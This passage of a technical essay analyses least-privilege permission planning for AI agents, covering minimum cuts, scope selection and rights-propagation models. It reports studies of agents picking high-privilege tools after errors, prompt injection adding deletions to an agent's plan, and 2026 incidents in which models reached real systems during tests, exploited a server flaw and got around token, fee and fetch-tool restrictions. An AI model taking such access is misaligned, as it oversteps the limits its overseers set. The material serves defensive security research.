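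The problem is hard only if the agents have different forbidden targets and removing a link removes it for everyone. If all the agents have the same forbidden targets, merging them gives an ordinary minimum cut. If each link checks which agent is asking, the organisation can close it for one agent and leave it open for another. The plan then splits into k separate minimum cuts, each of which can be solved exactly. In the gateway example this takes two changes instead of one, but the engineering agent can keep using links that are closed to the finance agent.

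### Separate identities

Separate permissions also resolve conflicts between tasks. In the five-task example, the organisation can use one identity for invoices and timesheets, a second for expenses and bonuses, and a third for refunds. No identity has both links of any server, so the organisation keeps all five tasks.

Finding the fewest identities is the graph-colouring problem, with tasks as vertices, conflicts as edges and identities as colours. Every vertex gets a colour, and no edge may join two vertices of the same colour. Any graph can be a pattern of conflicts, so the problem is NP-hard. But few organisations need the exact minimum. If no task conflicts with more than four others, five identities are always enough, because the planner can take the tasks in any order and give each an identity that none of its conflicting tasks has.

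Giving each task its own identity avoids the colouring problem. It also works when a dangerous path needs links from three or more tasks, which checking pairs of tasks would miss. It can't help with a task that is unsafe by itself, and the planner must still choose between alternative scopes for each task, but that choice is usually small enough for an exact search.

The system also needs a way to decide which identity a task gets, and asking the user may be a weak check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts.

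Separate identities are useful only if the agents behind them can't influence one another through shared resources or messages, which are the channels in Parisel's influence graph. In the five-task example, the invoices agent and the expenses job both use server 1. If the invoices agent has administrator rights there, it can take the job's stored ticket and connect to payroll after all. An agent that switches identities but keeps its memory can also carry malicious instructions from one task to the next. Each identity must have its own memory and working space, and no rights over the systems where the others run.

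| Planning situation | Equivalent problem | Difficulty | Practical escape | Origin of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task needs fixed permissions | Graph search | Easy | Not needed | Worked out here |
| Optional links have prices | Minimum cut | Easy | Not needed | Published, standard result |
| Optional tasks need permissions with fixed prices | Project selection | Easy | Not needed | Published, standard result |
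| Several scopes would do | Set cover | NP-hard, factor about ln n | Exact search for each task | Integer program published by Zhu and colleagues; hardness proofs worked out here |
| One credential opens many links | Minimum label cut | NP-hard, no factor of any fixed power of log n | One credential per agent | Published by Jha and colleagues; escape by Zhan and colleagues |
| An attack needs d permissions at once | Hitting set | NP-hard, factor d | Exact search if few permissions have to go | Worked out here |
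| Tasks are safe only apart, keep the most | Maximum independent set | NP-hard, no useful factor | Separate identities | Worked out here |
| Tasks are safe only apart, lose the least value | Vertex cover | NP-hard, factor 2 | Separate identities, or a minimum cut if each task uses one kind of link | Worked out here |
| k agents have different forbidden targets | Directed multicut | NP-hard, factor k | Separate permissions for each agent | Hardness published by Lee; application to agents worked out here |
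| Use the fewest identities | Graph colouring | NP-hard | One identity per task | Worked out here |

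## Exact minimal grants in published permission tables

Finding the smallest sufficient grant is NP-hard in general, but a single task usually involves few operations. Xu solved the problem exactly on the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods (operations that a program can request) in 517 services. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data such as mail and Teams messages. The table's 22,305 endpoint bindings record which permissions open each endpoint, Graph's equivalent of a method. Each of Xu's tasks had at most 25 operations, and for every task the search listed all the minimal sufficient grants without reaching its size limit.

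### Listing every minimal grant

Suppose a mail assistant has to list messages, read them and write drafts. An invented catalogue has four scopes:

| Scope | Needed operations it authorises | Other operations it authorises |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | List, read | Download attachments |
| Drafts | Write drafts | Delete drafts |
| Full mail | List, read, write drafts | Download attachments, delete drafts, send |
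| Assistant | List, read, write drafts | Read contacts |

Each needed operation has a list of scopes that would authorise it. A sufficient grant must include at least one scope from every list, so it is a hitting set for these lists. Xu's search finds every hitting set that would become insufficient if any scope were removed. The three here are Full mail alone, Assistant alone, and Read mail together with Drafts.

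Full mail authorises everything that Read mail and Drafts authorise together, plus sending, so it is not minimal. That leaves Assistant, which authorises four operations, and the pair of Read mail and Drafts, which authorises five. Only Assistant allows the agent to read contacts, and only the pair allows it to download attachments or delete drafts. Neither footprint contains the other, so the task has no single smallest grant.

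The vendor could solve this by adding a scope for the operations both grants authorise, which are exactly the three needed here. A customer can't add one because the vendor decides which scopes exist.

### When there is no single smallest grant

Xu found that this situation is common in Microsoft's catalogue and rare in Google's:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
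|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods of one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods from one service | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

The highest figure stands for only eight tasks. Xu attributes the difference between the vendors to Google's finer scopes.

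One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, a data warehouse. Two grants are minimal:

| Grant | Methods | Methods that change something | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A hijacked agent could alter more with the first grant and look at more with the second. (It is odd that a read-only credential should authorise 61 changes. Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request, so some of these methods may not change anything.)

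An organisation can choose between the two grants by giving each kind of method a weight. If a method that only reads counts as 1 and a method that changes something counts as w, the first grant scores 142 + 144w and the second scores 504 + 61w. The first grant is better if w is below about 4.4, and the second is better above that. A solver can find the best grant for any w, but the organisation has to decide how much worse a change is than a read.

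Xu scored the competing grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant includes administrative functions. Two of these measures rank the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs, 23.4% of the pairs for Graph with work accounts, and 15.7% of those for Graph applications. In almost all the other pairs, one grant is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so a planner who accepts the four measures can choose it without weighting them. The measures are crude, though, because one method that deletes a project may matter more than a hundred that read settings.

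Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they authorise. An agent can edit messages in a Teams channel with a minimal grant that authorises 6 operations or with one that authorises 265. In the median case, the widest minimal grant authorises 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest for Graph with work accounts, and twice as many for Google.

Microsoft rates nearly every permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings usually don't distinguish between competing grants. For example, two permissions that both allow an application to list and create permission grants are rated 4, although one opens 355 endpoints and the other 11. In the two main Graph modes, competing grants have equal ratings in 67.4% and 74.4% of pairs. The ratings are also equal in about 61% of the pairs where one grant strictly contains the other, even though those comparisons have a clear answer.

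### Solving for scopes while the agent works

MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues' system, computes a grant for each user request. The agent first submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope looks up the scopes for each call in a table built from the vendor's documentation, solves an integer program and asks the user to approve the result. It then blocks any call outside the approved scopes and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

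For the mail assistant, with r, d, f and a standing for Read mail, Drafts, Full mail and Assistant, the program is:

minimise 3r + 2d + 6f + 4a

subject to r + f + a ≥ 1 (for listing and for reading) and d + f + a ≥ 1 (for drafts)

The best solution is Assistant alone, with a total of 4. The program does not report that Read mail and Drafts together are also minimal. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

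Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications. The largest, Slack, has 247 methods and 84 scopes. Each integer program was small and quick to solve. For requests involving several applications, the whole run took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 4.91 seconds without it. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the run took 20.5 seconds.

Language models were also less accurate than the solver. Proprietary models found an optimal set of scopes for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%. But the solver's weights define which sets count as optimal. In the BigQuery example, a model that chose the read-only credential would count as over-privileged because that credential authorises more methods.

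Some excess permissions can be identified without careful weighing. Zhu and colleagues examined the ready-made connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their advertised actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail, but it requested scopes that authorised 50 methods and allowed it to modify and delete mail. Scopes that authorised 32 methods would have been enough.

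The result is minimal for the agent's plan, which may differ from the user's task. If instructions planted in an email cause the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope finds the smallest grant that permits the deletion. The user then has to notice the extra permission and refuse it.

An agent that revises its plan also collects permissions step by step, which can cause the greedy excess described earlier. Xu measured how often this happens on 23,448 generated workflows of two to eight methods. Choosing the narrowest minimal grant at each step gave a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Choosing the widest one at each step led to an excess in only 5.5%.

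But each of these workflows stayed within one Google service, whereas the agent in the earlier example where greedy planning failed needed mail, calendar and files. Xu also couldn't run the test on Graph, where competing minimal grants are much more common.

### What a permission table leaves out

Xu generated the tasks from the tables themselves. A typical Google task consists of every method for one kind of resource, which may include deleting it, while a real request may need only one or two of those methods. No public record shows which operations deployed agents need or how often. The shares of 3.2% and about 30% therefore describe the catalogues, and an organisation's own tasks could give quite different figures.

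The tables also list the operations a scope authorises but not the objects they can be used on. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub token. The token lets it call about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in any repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools in that repository.

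Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer scopes can't close this gap. A scope can permit transfers, but the user may want to pay a quarter of their balance at another bank, an amount nobody knows when the agent gets its permissions. In their system, PAuth, each server uses a language model to work out from the user's request which call to expect. If the balance is $400, the server accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101.

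In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that deviated from the user's task. It assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the server's model translates it correctly. When both assumptions hold, the server authorises a specific call, so no one has to choose between bundles of permissions.

Xu's search and MiniScope both start from a list of the operations the task needs. There may be no general method for producing that list. Xu cites a 2003 article in which Schneider argues that the minimum privilege is not generally computable.

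The halting problem shows how this can happen. A script might run a calculation and delete a file if the calculation ever finishes. It needs the right to delete only if the calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no method can decide for every program whether it will finish. An organisation can avoid the problem by fixing the list of operations in advance, or by estimating the list from what a program has done so far.

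### Learning what is needed from a log

Cloud platforms let customers write their own policies, so they depend less on the vendor's bundles. A policy on Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists the actions it allows, the resources they apply to and any conditions, such as a range of network addresses. A customer could write a policy that allows exactly the requests in a log. This would be the smallest policy that fits the log, but it would block the application the first time it needed a file with a new name.

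D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, look for the tightest policy that keeps the structure of the existing one. In their example, teaching assistants may upload files to any folder in a course archive. The log contains two uploads:

- fall/grade/h1/luke.doc
- fall/grade/t1/jane.doc

Their tool, IAM-PolicyRefiner, keeps the longest prefix the two paths share, so the new policy allows uploads only to paths that start with fall/grade/. Each further upload either fits this pattern or shortens it, so the tool never has to search through combinations.

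D'Antoni and colleagues prove that the result is the tightest policy of this form, provided no request matches two statements in the original policy. If a request matches two, either statement could cover it, and there may again be no single smallest policy. This occurred in 2 of the 11 real roles they tested. The new policies for those roles still allowed every logged request and granted nothing the old ones had refused.

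The roles came from four AWS accounts, with three months of logs for each role. The tool removed 76% of the allowed actions on average, and it cut one role from 726 actions to 20. It took at most 5.5 seconds per role on a machine with 96 virtual processors. AWS (2024) announced a customer feature that also recommends tighter policies based on past access.

D'Antoni and colleagues also tested whether the policies would block later work. Policies based on the first half of each log allowed every request in the full log. When the policies were based on the first tenth, one role's policy blocked 38% of all requests. Even a full three-month log would miss a job that runs once a year. An agent that gets new kinds of tasks could often be blocked for the same reason. Its log may also make unneeded tools look necessary, as PRISM's removal tests showed.

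Some rules depend on how the user and the resource are related. At a conference, for example, reviewers might be allowed to read every paper, although each reads only papers in their own field. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, use a solver to find the missing condition, which here is that the reviewer's field must match the paper's. Each new condition must still allow every logged request and must block at least one request that the old rule allowed but nobody made.

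Many conditions can meet this test, because the log doesn't show which unused permissions the organisation wants to keep. Wu and colleagues deliberately loosened eight rules and generated logs to match the original rules. Their tool recovered the intended condition for six of the eight. They recommend that administrators review its proposals.

Organisations often group permissions into roles instead of writing a policy for each account. Role mining looks for the fewest roles that reproduce an existing table of who may do what. Xu reports that Vaidya, Atluri and Guo proved in 2007 that this is NP-hard. Crampton and colleagues found in 2024 that role mining's two natural objectives lead to a range of trade-offs instead of one optimum. Even an exact solution would only describe existing access more compactly and would keep any excess permissions.

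### What agents do when they have a choice

When an agent has more tools than it needs, the model decides which of them to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the 544 scenarios mentioned earlier. Each scenario has three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which can do the job, but the low-privilege tools could return temporary errors. The researchers counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%.

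Errors made high-privilege tool use more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. General safety training did not reliably help. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

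*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tests a cheaper remedy on the same scenarios. Each tool's description ends with a label such as "write, cost 3/10". In some runs the agent also gets an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry before switching to a more powerful tool. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails and any later call succeeds. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest gain in tasks finished safely:

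| What the agent gets | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Finished without a high-privilege tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved early use but hardly changed how often the agent finished safely. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then used a high-privilege one, although retrying any low-privilege tool would have worked. With five of the eight models tested, the agent finished safely in fewer than a third of scenarios even under the best combination. Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies, so current rates may differ.

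Xu tested the choice of grant directly by giving six frontier models a task and a list of minimal and larger grants, then asking them to pick the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This is far better than the results for tool selection, but these models were explicitly told to minimize added authority and had no failing tools to work around.

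In 22.1% of those decisions, however, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. In a separate test, where every option was minimal, the models picked the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant authorised. A planner can calculate all four measures from the vendor's table and remove the inferior grants before a model or user chooses.

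## Access the map leaves out or the agent creates

An exact plan is exact only for the graph it was computed on. That graph can be wrong because nobody recorded a link, because the network changes, or because an agent acquires or grants rights after the planner has finished. A minimum cut blocks every path in the graph, but it may not block paths the graph leaves out.

### Rights that produce rights

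Some rights let their holder change who holds other rights. The owner of a file can allow others to read it, a helpdesk account can reset passwords, and an agent that sets up cloud servers can issue credentials for them. Before granting such a right, an organisation wants to know what an agent could eventually obtain with it.

No method can answer this question for every system, as Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They describe a system by a table with a row for each account and a column for each account or file. Each cell lists the rights the row's account has over the column's item. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, accounts or files. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another account the right to read it.

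A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. Many leaks are harmless, since owners are supposed to share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the trusted accounts from the table and asking whether the remaining ones could spread the right.

Their proof turns the table into a computer. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its rules determine, from the state and the symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The table can imitate any such machine:

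| Turing machine | Table of rights |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | An account |
| The order of the cells | Each account owns the next one |
| The symbol in a cell | A right that the account has over itself |
| The state and the position of the head | A further right that the account under the head has over itself |
| A rule | One or two commands |
| The machine reaches its final state | The right that stands for this state leaks |

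At most one command applies at any time, so the table goes through the same steps as the machine. A method that could always decide whether a right leaks could therefore decide whether any given machine reaches its final state, which Turing proved impossible.

The machine may need any amount of tape, which new accounts in the table provide. Without commands that create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the hardest form of Stackelberg planning. It is also decidable if every command performs a single operation, though Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. They classed the single-operation version as NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. It is NP-hard because a command's conditions can test whether k accounts form a clique. Tripunitara and Li later found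 and corrected an error in the proof that the problem is in NP, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. A defender who accepts false alarms can get a cautious answer for any system by ignoring all deletions and letting a single stand-in represent every account or file that the commands might create. Commands check only for the presence of rights, so these simplifications can make more commands possible but never fewer. The table now has a fixed size and only gains rights, so if the defender keeps applying every possible command, it eventually stops changing. If the agent then has no right to payroll, it can't get one in the real system. If it does have one, the danger may be real or may come from the simplification.

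### A model with a fast exact test

*Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which the question takes only linear time. Lipton and Snyder (1977) published the method in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. In this system, the take-grant model, the rules are the same for everyone. Bishop lists them in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*:

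- With a take right over a node, an agent can copy any right that the node holds.
- With a grant right over a node, an agent can give the node any right that the agent holds.
- An agent can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- An agent can give up its own rights.

Suppose Omar's agent can log in to payroll and has a take right over Ana's agent. Power seems to run only from Omar's agent to Ana's, yet Ana's agent can get the payroll login if both cooperate:

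1. Ana's agent creates a folder and has take and grant rights over it.
2. Omar's agent takes the grant right over the folder from Ana's agent.
3. Omar's agent grants its payroll login to the folder.
4. Ana's agent takes the login from the folder.

Bishop's general rule is that a single take or grant edge between two cooperating agents, in either direction, lets each obtain everything the other has. If every node can act, Ana's agent can therefore gain payroll access exactly when a chain of such edges, in any directions, connects it to somebody who has it. Files can't act, so the exact test has further conditions for chains that run through them, but it still takes linear time. Bishop also gives a linear-time test for theft, in which the agent obtains the right without any holder granting it.

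The question stays easy even though agents can create any number of nodes, because a new node connects only to its creator's chain and can't join two separate chains. The planner can therefore still use a minimum cut. It treats all nodes as active, ignores the direction of take and grant edges, and connects every node with access to payroll to the target. Removing a minimum cut from this graph keeps Ana's agent out of payroll, whatever rights the agents later pass around or create.

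An organisation can choose delegation rules that keep the question decidable. Bishop describes another class of systems with this property, in which a new account never has more rights than its creator and no two types of account can create each other. For AI agents, a planning agent could then start worker agents with some of its own permissions, but workers couldn't start planners. An agent that can write new access policies or run scripts that issue credentials may fall outside every such class. Parisel adds that an agent without access to sensitive data can still be dangerous if it can approve somebody else's access.

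### Networks that change after the planning

Sessions change the graph even if nobody changes an access right. Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2023) measured the effect in *Catch Me if You Can*, where the defender turns some machines into decoys that end the attack if the attacker enters one. One type of attacker can't recognise decoys and picks a shortest path at random. The other type recognises them and goes around, so the defender can only stop an attack from an entry node by cutting that node off completely.

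The researchers tested plans on a generated network in which each possible session was on or off with equal probability. They compared a plan that was optimal for one snapshot of the network with plans optimised for several snapshots together, and tested them all on 100,000 new snapshots.

| Snapshots used in planning | Success of an attacker who can't recognise decoys | Success of an attacker who can |
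|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 97.2% |
| 10 | 74.3% | 90.3% |
| 100 | 73.3% | 88.9% |
| Estimated limit for any plan | 72.4% | 88.9% |

A slower method that combined plans from many batches of snapshots reached 72.9% against the first type of attacker. Against the second type, the static plan cut off the equivalent of two of the 72 entry accounts, while the best plan cut off eight. The paper gives the number of decoys as 20 in one place and 10 in another.

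The test network was unusually hard to defend. It allowed about 36,000 sessions, enough for each of its 72 users to have one on each of its 500 computers. When Ngo and colleagues examined 102 days of logins at a real organisation with 270 users, they found only 1,015 distinct user-computer pairs, or fewer than four computers per user. They then placed these sessions on a generated network and planned the defence using the first 250 hours of data. Over the following weeks, ten decoys held the attackers' success rate, averaged over both types, to 5.8%. Protection weakened visibly during one week with a burst of new connections, and Ngo and colleagues recommend updating the plan regularly.

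These averages describe an attacker who strikes at a random moment, but a patient attacker can do better. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a domain administrator who uses one machine daily and another only when needed. A snapshot will usually miss the administrator's session on the second machine, but an attacker who controls that machine can wait for the administrator to log in. To stop such an attacker, the defender needs a cut through the combined graph of every session that may ever occur. Dunagan and colleagues used the same conservative graph for Heat-ray. A minimum cut on it is still quick to compute, though it may need more blocks.

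A defender can also respond to an attack in progress. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) describes a system that uses security alerts to estimate which part of a network an intruder has reached. The system blocks traffic out of suspicious parts and reopens them if they come to look less suspicious. If the expected loss from further blocking exceeds that from a false alarm, it has every computer reinstalled. It chooses its blocks greedily because simulating the future effects of each option would take too long.

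Kim and colleagues tested the system in simulations of a network with five parts. The defender's average cost under attack was 546 with blocking and reinstallation, versus 596 with reinstallation alone, although the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. In runs without an attack, the system needlessly reinstalled everything 5.5% of the time. The simulated intruder moved with fixed probabilities that the defender knew. Kim and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

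Change can also hurt an attacker whose knowledge is out of date. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, using a simulated enterprise network with 11 hosts. They trained attack agents on five versions of the network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. The new addresses alone made some trained agents fail. Agents based on language models needed no training on the network and had the highest success rate on the new version, though they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions. Renumbering machines therefore seems a poor defence against language-model agents, which organisations now have to plan for. These agents also saw only what they had discovered themselves, so such an attacker does not need the defender's map and may find links missing from it.

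### Paths nobody drew

Even an up-to-date map can leave out a type of path. Every case that PRISM's graph missed involved credentials that the agent had passed on in ordinary language. Luo and colleagues suggest marking sensitive data so that the mark follows it through the model's text.

The take-grant model helps explain these misses. Bishop separates the transfer of rights from the transfer of information. If Omar's agent reads a file and writes a summary for Ana's agent, Ana's agent learns what the file contains without gaining any right to it. But a password or access token is information that gives its reader a right. To include such cases, a planner has to draw an edge wherever text can travel from a stored credential to an agent. This would cover credentials passed on in ordinary language, but it would also add many edges that no attack could use.

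Several incidents in 2026 began with a link that the people in charge believed was closed. In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. On a map based on those instructions, the models had no path to any outside system, so a planner would have reported complete separation without blocking anything.

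Anthropic later called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they did. This gives a planner little reassurance, since a link missing from the map can cause harm even if the agent is only pursuing its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. They fall into four categories:

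- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. The software flaw is an edge that a map of access rights would not show, and the two restrictions are edges that a planner would have counted as blocked. The form was open to anyone, so the edge to it was permitted and only its use was wrong. Blocking edges could have prevented that submission only by removing access to the form.

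Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Because this block is so close to the agent, the defender doesn't need a map of the internet beyond it.

Axios reports that OpenAI has disclosed similar incidents, in which its models reached real systems during safety testing. Axios says the two companies' disclosures raise new questions about how AI developers secure their test environments.

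Barriers that Anthropic had set up correctly seem to have held. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools and found no case in which a model had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is one company's review of its own systems, but it suggests that errors in the map are a bigger problem than blocks that fail.

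### What missing links do to a perfect cut

Suppose a planner has found a perfect cut, but the map lacks 50 links that could bypass it, each with an independent 1% chance of being usable. The chance that none is usable is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the agent has about a 39% chance of getting past the cut.

The inputs are invented, and nobody can count the links missing from a map. The result also assumes that the links work or fail independently. If all 50 rely on the same forgotten password, they work or fail together, and the chance that at least one works is only 1%. If no two can work at the same time, the chance is 50%.

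For comparison, with a budget of five blocks, Guo and colleagues' exact plans lowered the attacker's success rate by at most 4.1 percentage points more than greedy blocking did. The table applies the 50 missing links to three of their results, assuming that an attacker succeeds if either a known path or a missing link works. The last column shows greedy blocking after the defender has found and closed 25 of the links.

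| Network and budget | Greedy plan | Exact plan | Greedy plan with half the missing links closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 nodes, 5 blocks | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.627 |
| 12,001 nodes, 5 blocks | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.515 |
| 12,001 nodes, 10 blocks | 0.622 | 0.466 | 0.515 |

With five blocks, a better map helps much more than a better plan. With ten, the exact plan helps more because it often closes every known path. Missing links reduce the advantage of exact planning by 39% in each row. The exact plans took less than a tenth of a second to compute, whereas finding 25 unknown links could take people weeks. Computing the exact plan is therefore worthwhile, though the missing links are a reason not to rely on it alone.

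### Using the cut to find what the map lacks

A missing link can bypass a cut by itself only if it leads from a node that the agent can still reach to one that still leads to the target. The planner can count these pairs. In Ana's network, suppose any node might have an unknown link to any other, each with probability 1%:

| What the defender removes | Nodes the agent still reaches | Nodes that still lead to the target | Pairs | Chance of a bypass |
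|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's group membership and her rights on the test machine | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9.6% |
| The Helpdesk group's rights on the file server and Ana's rights on the test machine | 3 | 4 | 12 | 11.4% |
| Omar's two sessions | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Ana's membership and rights, and Omar's two sessions | 2 | 2 | 4 | About 4% |

(The counts include the laptop and Domain Admins.) The first three plans are minimum cuts, and counting the pairs gives the defender a reason to avoid the second plan. The fourth plan consists of two complete cuts, one near the agent and one near the target. The second cut more than halves the chance of a bypass, because most unknown links would get the agent past only one of the cuts. It adds nothing on the known map, where the first cut already brings the attacker's success rate to zero, so a planner who minimises the number of blocks on that map would never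 choose the fourth plan.

An exact cut also shows where to place monitoring, because it divides the network into nodes the agent can reach and nodes it can't. If the agent appears on a node it shouldn't be able to reach, either the map lacks a link or a block has failed. These alerts should be rare, which makes them easier to investigate than alerts about merely unusual activity. Anthropic now uses a similar check during its tests, with a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

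The defender can also look for errors by testing the plan on a copy of the network. In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents proposed defences against a recorded attack and wrote them as commands for real network devices. The researchers then reran the attack on an emulated network. Of 1,782 attempts, 46.7% both hindered the attack and left the local network and the internet connection working. A single agent with the same model and tools achieved this in 10.7% of its attempts. Combining successful defences stopped helping after the fourth, when the attack completed about half as many steps as before.

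More than half of the proposed changes therefore failed on the emulated network, which is a reason to test a computed plan before relying on it. But the recorded attacker followed a script and did not look for new routes, so a successful test shows only that the defence works against that attack. When a test or an alert reveals an unexpected route, the planner can add it to the graph as a new edge and recompute the cut, much as the double-oracle algorithm does after each new attack path.
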